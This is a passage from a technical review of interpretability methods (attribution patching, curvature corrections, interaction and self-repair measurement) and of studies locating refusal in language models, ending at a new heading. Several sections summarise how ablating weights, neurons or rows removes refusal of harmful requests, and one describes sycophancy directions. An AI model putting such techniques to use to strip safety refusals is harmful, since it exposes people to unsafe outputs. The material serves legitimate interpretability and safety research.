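error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder, where |remainder| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³ / 6

Here δ is the change in the component's activation, H is the Hessian, and L₃ is an upper bound on how fast H can change between the old activation and the new one. The correction adds the first term to the estimate and omits the remainder.

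Computing the whole Hessian would take far too long, but the correction requires only its product with δ. A first backward pass gives the gradient g. A second differentiates g · δ to give Hδ, and multiplying that by δ gives δᵀHδ. On Pythia-410M, attribution patching took 0.8 seconds per prompt for all components, and the corrected version took 2.2 seconds. The corrected version is this fast because it handles all components in a single product, but this adds off-diagonal Hessian terms to each component's own curvature. Isolating one component's curvature requires a separate product, and ablating the component takes less compute than that.

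When the change is large, Zhang and Wang divide it into K equal steps and apply the correction at each one, which shrinks the bound on the error by a factor of K². For the sigmoid, using three steps instead of one improves the estimate from −0.059 to −0.449. Averaging the gradients at 5, 3 and 1 gave a closer estimate and needed half as many backward passes.

The same calculation gives a warning sign, the reliability score:

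R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|g · δ|)

The ratio R is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. A small R suggests that the estimate is sound, and an R near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate itself. In the sigmoid example R is about 3, which is a clear warning even though the second-order correction recovers little of the missing effect. R is undefined for a completely flat function, because both terms are zero.

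Zhang and Wang tested the correction on three kinds of task. In name identification, the model has to name the recipient, as before. In number comparison, it has to complete a sentence about a war with a year later than the war's start year. In factual recall, it has to give the next word of a factual statement. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects.

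| Model and task | First-order estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, name identification | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, number comparison | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| GPT-2, name identification | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, name identification | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to changes too large for a second-order expansion. The correction can fail in the same way for a sigmoid. If an activation goes from 2 to −4, the true change in the sigmoid's output is −0.86 and the first-order estimate is −0.63. Adding the second-order term gives −2.07, even though the output can't change by more than 1. The reliability score is 2.3, close to its value in the earlier example, where the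 correction helped slightly. A high score means the estimate is doubtful, but not that a one-step correction will improve it.

The estimates for factual recall hardly improved, and curvature is probably not the whole explanation. Integrated gradients for a single head should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, however curved the function is. With ten points, their error on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B was still 40.6%, almost the same as the 40.7% for the five-step correction. More points do not seem to help, since the error on name identification in Pythia-410M was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. Perhaps the metric changes abruptly between the points, or the ablations differ in some detail from the change whose effect the gradients estimate. The published errors are not enough to tell these possibilities apart.

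### Finding the doubtful estimates

In GPT-2, head L4H11, which detects repeated tokens, had a measured effect of 0.765 on name identification, the seventh largest among 144 heads. Its first-order estimate was only 0.174, which ranked it 27th, so someone who ablated only the 20 heads with the highest estimates would have missed it. Its reliability score of 1.32 was a clear warning. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, but the corrected estimate was still only about half the true effect, which ablating the head would have measured exactly.

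The score performs less well over all components. On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang tested whether it could find estimates with a relative error above 50%. With a threshold of 0.3, it found 89% of them, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged had errors that large. For every 1,000 estimates, the score flags about 400, 144 of them correctly, and misses 18 bad ones. About 16% of all estimates were bad, so a flag roughly doubles the probability that an estimate is bad.

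This is still useful for choosing which low-scored components to ablate, since a false alarm leads to only one more ablation. But the number of flags is hard to predict. In another analysis of the same model, the same threshold flagged only 7% of components.

None of the three tasks involves refusal. The main experiments changed a single token or swapped two names and measured the probability of one correct next word, while harmful and harmless requests usually differ in many tokens. Two further experiments are more encouraging. The one-step correction lowered the average error by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M when Zhang and Wang swapped whole entities, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, and it lowered the median error by about 80% in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B when they used zero as the reference value. This study did not test whether the refusal margin behaves more like name identification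 or factual recall, and the answer would make a large difference.

### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the response of the later network, not from the non-linearity at the component. Their evidence comes from neurons, where the curvature of the metric was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction that used only the local curvature had an error above 750%. This seems to contradict Kramár and colleagues, who removed most of the false negatives in attention by recomputing a single local step, the softmax.

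In attention, Kramár and colleagues replaced queries and keys, which feed directly into the softmax, while Zhang and Wang replaced head outputs, which come after it. A head's own softmax therefore cannot cause error in Zhang and Wang's estimates, so the curvature must come from later in the network. This also limits their comparison with AtP*, because its attention correction has nothing to fix at a head's output. Zhang and Wang also had to write their own version of AtP*, and their description of GradDrop does not match the original.

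The evidence from neurons is weaker than it looks. If a neuron has input z and output f(z), the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = f″(z) · ∂M/∂f + f′(z)² · ∂²M/∂f²

The effect of the local curvature f″(z) on the metric is scaled by ∂M/∂f, the metric's gradient at the neuron's output. The local correction that Zhang and Wang describe, ½ f″(z)δ², omits this factor. The factor varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron, so omitting it could by itself explain the poor correlation and the very large errors.

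Another of their results suggests that much of the error comes from the local step. In Pythia-2.8B, scoring neurons at their inputs gave a median error of 35.4%, while scoring them at their outputs gave 6.2%. Patching a neuron's input has the same effect on the rest of the network as patching its output, so the gap must come from the activation function in between. Kramár and colleagues score neurons at their outputs for this reason.

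The source of the error therefore depends on the component. For queries, keys and neuron inputs, much of the error comes from the next operation. An experimenter can avoid that part by recomputing the attention weights for queries and keys, and by scoring neurons at their outputs. For head outputs, no similar fix is available, and the reliability score is a better guide to which estimates need checking.

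### Learning the error from a few ablations

All of these methods try to calculate the error from the network's derivatives. Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) instead measure the error on some components and use it to correct the others. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on two patterns. The errors of many components have the same sign on a single prompt, and each component tends to have a similar error across many prompts of the same task.

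For a single prompt, the method ablates a sample of components spread evenly over the ranking and adds their median error to every estimate it has not checked. If five sampled neurons have errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, it adds 0.02 to the unchecked estimates. The mean would be 0.096, mostly because of the neuron with an error of 0.40. The method uses the remaining ablations on the neurons with the largest estimates.

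With 256 ablations in each 14,336-neuron layer of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time on the largest estimates alone. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the largest estimates instead, the average error rose in eight of nine settings.

This correction makes the estimated effect sizes more accurate, but it does little to find components that the ranking missed. Adding the same number to all unchecked estimates doesn't change their order when they are ranked by signed value. A ranking by absolute value can change, but no score moves by more than the number added, so a badly underestimated component will usually stay far down the list. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

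Over many prompts, the method can correct each component's estimate using that component's average error on a few earlier prompts. This can move a single badly underestimated component up the ranking. For factual recall, the correction lowered the error in the average effects by 75% to 79% in two models. For name identification in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it raised the error by 52%, which Zhang and colleagues think may be due to how they selected the measurements. Where the correction helped, they project that the method would need between 500 and 2,700 prompts to save as much compute as the initial ablations used.

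A search for refusal components with a hundred prompts is too small for that, so only the single-prompt correction would be practical. Zhang and colleagues tested it on name identification, factual recall and subject–verb agreement, and errors in the refusal margin may not share a sign as they did in those tasks. The sampled ablations can be used to check this before any correction is applied. If the errors don't share a sign, they will be scattered around zero.

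## Components whose effects do not add up

The corrections in the previous section are meant to better estimate the effect of ablating one component while the rest of the network stays intact. Even exact values of this effect for every component would not show how the components affect one another.

### The cross term

Take two components with activations a and b, and shift them by δ_a and δ_b. To second order, the metric becomes

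M(a + δ_a, b + δ_b) ≈ M(a, b) + g_a δ_a + g_b δ_b + ½ H_aa δ_a² + ½ H_bb δ_b² + H_ab δ_a δ_b

The H_aa and H_bb terms come from curvature within one component, so the effect of ablating that component alone already includes them. The last term, the cross term, contains H_ab, the rate at which the gradient for one component changes as the other component changes. If only one component changes, the other's δ is zero and so is the cross term. Measurements of one component at a time therefore never include it.

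An experimenter can measure the interaction without any derivatives, from four runs of the model:

interaction = M(both ablated) − M(a ablated) − M(b ablated) + M(intact)

The interaction between two components is the effect of ablating both minus the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. It is zero if the effects add up, and it equals the cross term in the second-order expansion if that expansion is accurate.

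### Two small examples

Two heads are redundant if each can recognise a harmful request and either one is enough to trigger a refusal. The function M = a + b − ab, where a and b are the heads' activations, behaves this way because it is 1 when at least one activation is 1, and 0 when both are 0. Suppose both activations are 1 and ablation sets them to 0. The gradient of M with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0 here, and the gradient with respect to b is also 0. Removing either head alone leaves M at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

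Two components are mutually dependent when the behaviour requires both. Suppose one head detects the request and a later neuron turns this into a refusal. This can be modelled as M = ab, with a = b = 1. Both gradients are 1, and removing either component lowers M from 1 to 0. Removing both also lowers M to 0, because the first removal already eliminates the whole effect.

In the table, the cost of an ablation is the amount by which it lowers M.

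| | M = a + b − ab | M = ab |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for each component | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of removing a alone | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of removing b alone | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of separate costs | 0 | 2 |
| Cost of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Cross term H_ab δ_a δ_b | −1 | +1 |

The second-order expansion is exact for both functions, so the cross term accounts for the whole gap between the summed and joint costs.

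When heads are redundant, removing just one changes nothing, so the gradient and a real ablation both correctly give zero. Under saturation, by contrast, a real ablation shows that the gradient estimate is wrong. Integrated gradients, curvature corrections and AtP* could at best reproduce the zero that redundancy produces. Ablating a sample of low-scored components one at a time, which guards against bad estimates, would also give zero.

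Mutual dependence is less dangerous in a search than redundancy, which can keep both components off the list. With mutual dependence, both components get high scores and only their sum is too large. Both kinds of interaction matter for predicting pruning damage, since pruning removes many components together.

### Self-repair

When an experimenter ablates a component in a transformer, later components receive a different residual stream in the same forward pass, and their outputs can change in a way that makes up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and it involves no retraining. The components that compensate often become important only after the ablation.

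*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that some components compensate when others are missing. In 2023, Wang and colleagues worked out the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for name identification. Three heads, the primary name-movers, attend to the recipient's name from the end of the prompt and write it to the output. Wang and colleagues also found eight backup name-movers, which take over when the primaries are missing. McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation the same year as the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda identified normalisation as one contributor to this compensation.

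Gong and colleagues measured this compensation by adding up what each group of heads writes directly towards the recipient's name and away from the other name:

| Group | Intact model | Primaries removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name-movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name-movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin between the two names | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The primaries had supplied 2.52 of the margin, yet it fell by only 0.28. The backups compensated for 1.11 of the loss and the other heads for 1.17, although the paper concentrates on the backups. At least one of these other heads normally suppresses the recipient's name, so part of the 1.17 may come from weaker suppression.

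The ablation costs show how badly separate measurements can mislead:

| Heads removed | Sum of separate costs | Joint cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primaries | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads together did almost twice as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each one separately. Gong and colleagues report that the effects were approximately additive for a random set of the same size, but they give no figure.

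The effects within each group nearly add up, so most of the interaction is between the groups. The primaries have a joint effect of 0.28 and the backups 0.30, which leaves 0.72 of the total 1.30 for the interaction between them. An experimenter who had found only the primaries might compare the sum of their individual effects, 0.30, with their joint effect, 0.28, and conclude that the effects add up. The experimenter would be right about those three heads but would learn nothing about the eight backups that can replace them.

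### Looking for backups after removing the primaries

Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, starts from a set of components that the experimenter already considers important. It ablates every other component twice, once in the intact model and once with that set removed, and ranks components by the growth in their effect:

growth = size of effect with the primaries removed − size of effect in the intact model

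The size of an effect is a squared distance between the logits before and after the ablation, with more weight on probable tokens. The method therefore needs no metric specific to the behaviour.

Gong and colleagues tested the ranking on the eight known backup heads. The table gives the chance that a backup head ranks above another head, which would be 0.5 under random guessing.

| Score | Intact model | Primaries removed | Difference |
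|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |

In the intact model, real ablation did slightly worse than the gradient scores. Removing the primaries helped, but a head that had been important all along still ranked high. Subtracting each head's score in the intact model made the largest difference, because it left only the increase that followed the removal. With this subtraction, the gradient scores did nearly as well as ablation.

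The result depends on removing the right heads. When Gong and colleagues removed sets of three other heads, matched to the primaries in depth and in the damage they caused, the figure fell to about 0.40. Knowing only one of the three primaries was enough to reach 0.94, but adding four irrelevant heads to the primaries lowered the figure to 0.74. Normalisation explains little of the signal, since the backups kept about 80% of their growth when the normalisation factors were held at their original values.

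Because only eight of the 141 candidates are backups, even a score of 0.941 can leave errors at the top of the ranking, and only four of the top eight were backups. When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of heads in GPT-2, the rank correlation between each remaining head's growth and its measured contribution to the repair averaged only 0.12, though it was positive in 11 of 12 cases. In eight other models, they used conditional co-ablation to choose extra heads to remove alongside those that continue repeated sequences. Removing the chosen heads did more damage than removing random ones in every model. But GradDrop, applied to the intact model, did about as well on average and beat conditional co-ablation in three of the eight.

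The paper also proves that no score can find a completely dormant backup if it relies only on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model. The proof uses the same function as the redundancy example above. If a is a primary path with value 1, the gradient and ablation effect of the backup b are both zero, as they would be for an irrelevant component. Real backups are not completely dormant, which may be why the scores in the intact model did somewhat better than guessing.

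### Weak alone and strong in combination

An experimenter can test every combination of components if there are few enough of them. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, chose ten heads from the same GPT-2 circuit and used mean ablation to test all 1,024 subsets. They recorded each head's effect by itself and the largest increase in that effect across all combinations with the other nine. A positive effect supports the right name.

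| Head | Effect alone | Largest increase in combination |
|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | −0.052 | 0.586 |
| L4H11 | −0.020 | 0.461 |
| L10H0 | −0.235 | 1.018 |
| L8H6 | 0.467 | 1.348 |
| L9H6 | 0.153 | 0.038 |

Aghilar and colleagues describe L9H9, L4H11 and L10H0 as nearly invisible when patched one at a time. That description fits L9H9 and L4H11, but L10H0 alone had a larger effect than L9H6, with the opposite sign. Effect size also depends on the ablation method. L4H11 had one of the largest effects when Zhang and Wang replaced its activation with one from a contrasting prompt.

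The large increases are also less distinctive than they seem. Each is a maximum over 512 combinations, and nine of the ten heads had an increase above 0.4. L8H6 had the largest increase and was also the strongest head alone. So a weak effect alone does not rule out a strong one in combination, but large increases are not specific to hidden heads.

The pairs include both kinds of interaction from the small examples. Heads that continue repeated patterns and heads that suppress the wrong name depended on each other, with an average synergy of 0.383 and almost no redundancy. The head that detects duplicate tokens and the pattern-continuing head could partly replace each other, with a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy.

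Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, report redundancy among residual-stream directions for sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). They prompted Gemma-2 to agree out of warmth, for approval or to avoid conflict, and found up to eight directions for each reason. Adding the directions to a neutral run reproduced 86% of the change in behaviour for warmth, 98% for approval and 40% for avoiding conflict. Removing them from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer.

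Jain and colleagues conclude that the model has other ways to represent the same behaviour. Their comparison probably overstates this, because zeroing a whole layer damages much more than sycophancy, and almost any targeted change would look small by comparison. They also found that the three kinds of sycophancy rely largely on the same attention heads, so ablating those heads together would be unlikely to remove one kind without affecting the others.

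### Refusal neurons that nearly add up

The evidence on refusal includes a case where interactions were small. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for the neurons behind refusal in Qwen3-4B, which has 350,208 neurons. They ran each harmful prompt twice, once as written and once with letters swapped in a key word, such as "metahmphetamine". The swap leaves the request readable but disturbs the model's recognition of the word. Each neuron then gets the score

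score = c · (activation on the altered prompt − activation on the original)

Here c measures how strongly the neuron's outgoing weights point towards the refusal tokens and away from the compliance tokens. Like attribution patching, the formula is linear in the change in activation, but it uses c, which comes directly from the weights, instead of a gradient. The method therefore needs two forward passes and no backward pass. However, it includes only a neuron's direct effect on the output, not any effect through later layers.

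Liu and colleagues ablated pairs of the 15 highest-scoring neurons and calculated how far each pair was from adding up:

violation = |joint effect − sum of separate effects| / |joint effect|

The average violation was 0.022, meaning that the sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by about 2%. The violation is 0.48 for the 11 name-mover heads in GPT-2 and 1 for both small examples.

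They also divided the top 50 neurons into 22 that promote refusal and 28 that suppress compliance. Ablating both groups together had an effect within 12.6% of the sum of their separate effects. Ablating all 50 lowered the refusal margin by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them, and by 56.6% on 200 new prompts. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the margin by 0.2%.

The effect began to level off at about 37 neurons. A list that runs from large effects to small ones will flatten even if the effects add up perfectly, so the levelling off alone is not evidence of interactions. But on the new prompts, ablating the top 10 neurons lowered the margin by only 1.8%, while ablating the top 20 lowered it by 39.7%. If the effects added up and the ranking matched them, the first ten would have contributed at least as much as the next ten. Either the neurons interact or the ranking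 is a poor match for the ablation's effects. A poor match is plausible because the score measures a change between two prompts, whereas the ablation sets neurons to zero.

The pair test has a larger gap. The average of 0.022 covers only pairs whose neurons each had a measurable effect on their own, which excludes the kind of redundancy in M = a + b − ab. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot rule out interactions in circuits where the separate effects are too small to detect. The test also covers only neurons that had already scored highly, so it would miss backups outside the list, just as a test of the three primary name-movers would miss their backups.

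A test with more neurons at once gave similar results on Qwen3-4B. Liu and colleagues added up the predicted direct effects of the top 50 neurons and compared the total with the measured change in the final residual stream along the refusal direction. The predicted change was −38.5 and the measured change was −37.9, with an average error of 3.7%. For 1,000 neurons the error was 8.6%. On Llama-3.2-3B the measured effect exceeded the prediction by 11% for 50 neurons, 22% for 200 and 37% for 1,000. The excess may come from interactions or from the indirect effects that the score leaves out.

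The behaviour changed less than the margin did. With the 50 neurons ablated, Qwen3-4B changed the form of its response on 80% of 520 harmful prompts, but only three responses were classed as harmful compliance. Most often the model replaced its standard refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical, and these warnings persisted even when 500 neurons were ablated. So even if the 50 neurons' effects on the margin add up almost perfectly, the model has another way to avoid helping. Liu and colleagues report that in a smaller test, ablating 50 neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance. This is hard to reconcile with three in 520 unless warnings were counted as compliance in the smaller test.

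For sycophancy, ablating neurons together had a stronger effect on behaviour. In a test of only 30 questions, removing 20 neurons from Qwen3.5-2B lowered the number on which the model gave in to a user's repeated pushback from 11 (36.7%) to zero. The ablation also made the model less likely to correct a false claim in a single exchange, so these neurons did more than produce sycophancy.

### When effects should add up

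Two neurons in the same layer compute their activations independently from the same input. If their outgoing weights are the vectors u and v, they add a · u + b · v to the residual stream. By the chain rule, their cross term has the coefficient

H_ab = uᵀ K v

where K is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the stream after that layer. If the rest of the network responds linearly, K is zero and the effects add up exactly. This is more likely near the end of the network, where fewer non-linear steps remain. The 50 refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B are all in the last seven of its 36 layers.

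Neurons in different layers can also interact because the earlier one changes the later one's input. Liu and colleagues found a clear difference between same-layer and cross-layer pairs in Llama-3.1-8B. Attention heads can interact in more ways, because an earlier head can change both what a later head copies and where it attends. The name-movers in GPT-2 are also late, but more attention layers follow them.

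Small changes interact less. The cross term is a product of two changes, so halving both quarters it but only halves the first-order effects. Replacing activations with those from a similar prompt should therefore produce smaller interactions than setting them to zero, if the replacement values are closer to the originals than zero is.

The choice of metric can itself create interactions. Suppose the refusal margin is 6 and two neurons each contribute 3, with no interaction in the margin. If refusal and compliance are the only options, the probability of refusal is the sigmoid of the margin. Removing one neuron lowers this probability from 0.998 to 0.953, and removing both lowers it to 0.5. The drops from removing each neuron separately add up to 0.09, but removing both together lowers the probability by 0.498. Someone who measured the probability would find strong redundancy between the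 neurons, even though their contributions to the margin are additive. The refusal rate can mislead in the same way, since it hardly changes until the margin gets close to zero.

The effects of a large set of neurons may not add up even when the effects of each pair nearly do. Fifty neurons form 1,225 pairs. Suppose each neuron has an effect of 1 on its own and each pair has an interaction of 0.044, about 2% of the pair's summed effect. If all the interactions have the same sign, they total 54, more than the 50 from the separate effects. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically total about 1.5. The small error for 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B suggests that the interactions there either cancel or are much weaker than 0.044 for most pairs.

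### Why nobody measures every pair

A complete search for interactions would start with every pair, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. The table gives the number of ablation runs for one prompt.

| Ablations | 1,024 heads | 350,208 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Each component alone | 1,024 | 350,208 |
| Every pair | 523,776 | 61 billion |
| Every group of three | 178 million | 7 quadrillion |

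Ablating every pair of neurons in Qwen3-4B for a single prompt would take almost two years at a thousand runs per second. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir, 2026) searches an even larger set, the 663,552 neurons of one medical model, which form about 220 billion pairs. It uses a first-order score to shorten the list and then measures the remaining neurons one at a time. This is feasible, but both stages would miss a neuron with a perfect backup.

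Testing only pairs from a shortlist saves time but still misses any backup neuron that scored too low to be on the list. A shortlist of 500 neurons has 124,750 pairs, which require about 12 million runs for a hundred prompts.

Second derivatives can widen the search. Multiplying the Hessian by a change in one component gives that component's cross terms with every other component at once. For 500 shortlisted neurons, this takes 500 products per prompt and covers all their possible partners. The method works for M = a + b − ab, but it fails if M is the smaller of 1 and a + b, because every derivative is zero at a = b = 1 even though removing both components lowers M by 1.

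Some interactions do not appear in pairs. Aghilar and colleagues give the example of an output that is 1 when an odd number of three binary inputs are 1. If any one input is replaced by a random bit, the other two give no information about the original output, so all three are needed to predict it. Some interaction measures therefore give zero for every pair, while others spread the three-way effect across the pairs as values of plus or minus ¼.

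### Practical remedies

The simplest precaution is to ablate the selected components together and compare the result with the sum of their separate effects. This separates the error of the linear estimates from the interactions. Suppose the estimates for five neurons add up to −2.0, their measured effects add up to −1.6, and ablating all five changes the margin by −2.8. The linear estimates are off by 0.4 in total, and the interaction is −1.2. Comparing only −2.0 with −2.8 would not show the size of either, because they partly cancel. The check adds one run per prompt to the five separate ablations, but it detects only interactions within the selected set.

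The separate and joint ablations also have to use the same intervention, metric and prompts. Shreyas and colleagues altered neurons one at a time by evening out the sizes of their outgoing weights. In the BioMed-L3 model, altering the selected neurons this way raised the average margin on a set of medical questions, while replacing the activations of all 64 neurons with their means lowered accuracy on that benchmark by 3.3 percentage points. The comparison cannot show whether interactions contributed to these opposite results, because the two interventions were different and the margin covered only questions that the model had answered correctly.

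The experimenter may find backups outside the selected set by removing a few components and computing the scores again, much as greedy pruning does. In the redundancy example, the gradient for b is 0 while a is present and becomes 1 once a is removed. Ten rounds on a hundred prompts take 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes, regardless of the number of components. Ranking components by the change in score between rounds may help, since activation × gradient improved from 0.767 to 0.911 on GPT-2 when Gong and colleagues subtracted the intact score. The experimenter still needs a first component to remove, and if two components completely hide each other's effects, neither will rank near the top.

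Conditional ablation replaces the gradients with real ablations. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2, it took 283 forward passes per prompt beyond the intact run. That is about twice as many as ordinary ablation and half the 567 needed to measure each candidate's pairwise interactions with the three primaries. Applying it to every neuron in Qwen3-4B would take about 700,000 passes per prompt, so the neurons would first need to be shortlisted with a gradient score.

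The experimenter can also expose redundancy by starting with a run where all the components have been ablated and restoring them one at a time, instead of removing them from a run that refuses. When M = a + b − ab, restoring either component brings back the whole effect. This test misses mutual dependence, because restoring one component does nothing when M = ab. Gong and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues that uses both removal and restoration for this reason. Using both roughly doubles the number of runs.

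Learned masks change all the components together. Each component gets a gate between 0 and 1, and gradient descent adjusts the gates to preserve the behaviour while a penalty discourages keeping too many open. For the redundancy example, the quantity to minimise could be

(1 − M) + 0.1 × number of open gates

Keeping both components gives 0.2, keeping one gives 0.1, and keeping neither gives 1. The best mask therefore keeps one component and discards its backup, which is fine for finding a small working circuit but not for finding everything refusal can rely on. To find both, the objective has to reward destroying the behaviour with few removals:

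M + 0.1 × number of closed gates

Closing both gates now gives 0.2, compared with 1 for closing neither and 1.1 for closing one. However, gradient descent started with both gates fully open stays there, because the gradient of M is zero and the penalty rises as gates close. Starting with the gates half open avoids this. A thousand training steps on batches of ten prompts take 10,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes, however many gates there are.

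Averaging gradients while all components move together towards their reference values is another way to include interactions. In both small examples, this gives each component a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the joint effect of 1. EAP-IG uses such a path and needs only a handful of passes. The version that Gong and colleagues tested changed one attention layer at a time, so backups in other layers stayed intact. It was worse at finding the GPT-2 backups than any other score in the comparison (0.581).

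Shapley values extend the averaging to real ablations. A component's Shapley value is the average additional effect of removing it, taken over every possible removal order. In the redundancy example, removing a has an effect of 0 if it goes first and 1 if it goes second. With mutual dependence, the effects are 1 and 0 instead. Every component again gets 0.5, so the values divide the joint effect among the components but cannot distinguish a backup from a necessary partner. To distinguish them, the experimenter has to compare the four runs for a pair, with different sets of other components removed, and check the sign of the interaction.

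Ten components have 1,024 subsets, and each additional component doubles the number, so larger sets require sampling subsets. If replacement values are random, each subset also needs repeated runs, and Aghilar and colleagues give a bound on how many are enough. For a metric between 0 and 1, keeping the error below 0.05 for all 1,024 subsets with 95% confidence takes about 2,100 runs per subset, or 2.2 million in total. The bound is a worst case, and using a fixed reference value such as the mean removes the noise from random replacement. Even then, the number of subsets limits exact calculations to a few dozen components at most.

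## Where refusal has been located

Researchers have searched for refusal in single weights, rows of weight matrices, neurons, attention heads, whole layers' outputs, and directions in the residual stream. Most of these studies cover only one kind of component, and they often use different models, so their results are hard to compare.

### Single weights

In 2024, Wei and colleagues looked for the weights behind refusal in Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat, two models with extensive safety training. They scored weights on refusals of 420 harmful instructions and tested the result on 100 others. They call the scored parts neurons, but each is a single entry in a weight matrix.

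A set difference first excluded weights that matter for general text. Setting less than 3% of the 7B model's weights to zero then made it answer nearly all the harmful test prompts, while its average accuracy on six ordinary benchmarks stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 before. When the prompts included a jailbreak attack, less than 1% was enough. These are the best results from a search over both cut-offs, so cut-offs chosen in advance might do less well. Any response without a refusal phrase counted as an answer, even an incoherent one, although the benchmark scores suggest that the model could still write coherently.

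Three per cent of this model is about 200 million weights. The method takes the same share of every matrix row before applying the set difference, so every layer contributes candidates. The result is therefore evidence that refusal depends on a small share of the weights, but not that these weights are in one part of the network.

Wei and colleagues also compared the gradient score with Wanda, the score based on weights and their inputs. The gradient score did slightly better in early experiments, so they combined only that score with the set difference. Without the set difference, removing the top weights by either score also harmed general ability, so the contrast with general text seems to have mattered more than the choice of score.

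Their third selector used a probe on each attention head, trained to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. The probes were over 95% accurate on more than half of the 1,024 heads. For the same loss of general ability, removing the heads with the most accurate probes weakened refusal less than removing weights chosen by set difference. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because removing a whole head is a much coarser change than removing scattered weights. But if over 500 heads carry information about whether a request is harmful, one can hardly tell from probe accuracy which of them the model uses to refuse.

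In another test, removing the weights with the lowest refusal scores made the 7B model slightly more resistant to attacks. Wei and colleagues suggest that these weights undermine safety, but the score does not support this. It is an absolute value, so a weight that worked strongly against refusal would rank near the top. Removing 10% of the weights at random lowered average accuracy below 0.5, while removing low-scored weights left it largely stable, so the score does identify weights that matter little.

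Finally, they froze the highest-scoring weights and fine-tuned the model on harmless instructions. After training on ten examples with nothing frozen, the model answered 53% of the harmful test prompts. Freezing about 10% of the weights, over three times the 3% region, lowered this to 52%, and freezing 67% lowered it to 23%. With 100 examples, freezing 67% lowered the figure only from 94% to 89%.

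Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights. A simpler possible explanation is that earlier layers can still change the input to a frozen weight, and later layers can still override its output. Either way, fine-tuning can break refusal without changing the weights refusal most depends on, so a list of those weights is a poor guide to which parts of a model need protection.

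### Rows that fine-tuning changed

*Matryoshka attribution* searches for the part of fine-tuning that produced refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its components are rows of weight matrices, each as long as the residual stream. Each row's reference value is its value in the base model, before instruction tuning.

The method learns a mask instead of computing each row's score once. Every row has a score s, which determines a gate between 0 and 1:

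gate = σ(s + c)

Each training step draws a random budget k and sets c so that the gates add up to k. Suppose three rows have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, c is about −1.11 and the gates are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, the gates are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. A partly open gate gives the row a blend of its values in the two models. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores, so each score reflects its row's effect while many other rows are also partly changed.

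The gradient baseline, Expected Gradients, multiplies each weight's change during fine-tuning by a gradient averaged over random points between the original and fine-tuned models. This is an averaged form of the score for undoing training. The mask method is closely related, because the paper proves that one step of plain gradient descent on the mask gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients. Any advantage of the mask should therefore come mostly from later steps, which can take into account the rows the mask already favours.

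Restoring the rows that either method selected removed most refusals in both models, including on a benchmark that had played no part in the selection. The methods differed more in what else they damaged:

| Benchmark | 1B intact | 1B mask | 1B gradients | 8B intact | 8B mask | 8B gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 29.5 | 28.5 | 10.5 | 81.0 | 79.5 | 76.5 |
| Following instructions | 48.6 | 46.2 | 35.1 | 74.7 | 71.7 | 47.5 |
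| General knowledge | 43.6 | 43.6 | 32.6 | 69.1 | 69.5 | 67.8 |

The gradient baseline found rows that refusal depends on, but many of them also supported other abilities. Neither method used a contrast with general text. Adding one, as Wei and colleagues did with their scores, would have strengthened the gradient baseline and might have narrowed the gap without any learning.

Both methods restored 2% of the weights in the 1B model and 1% in the 8B model. This is weak evidence that refusal is more concentrated in the larger model, because the percentages were chosen and were not the smallest that would work. The number of weights restored rose from about 25 million to about 80 million.

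### Whole sublayers

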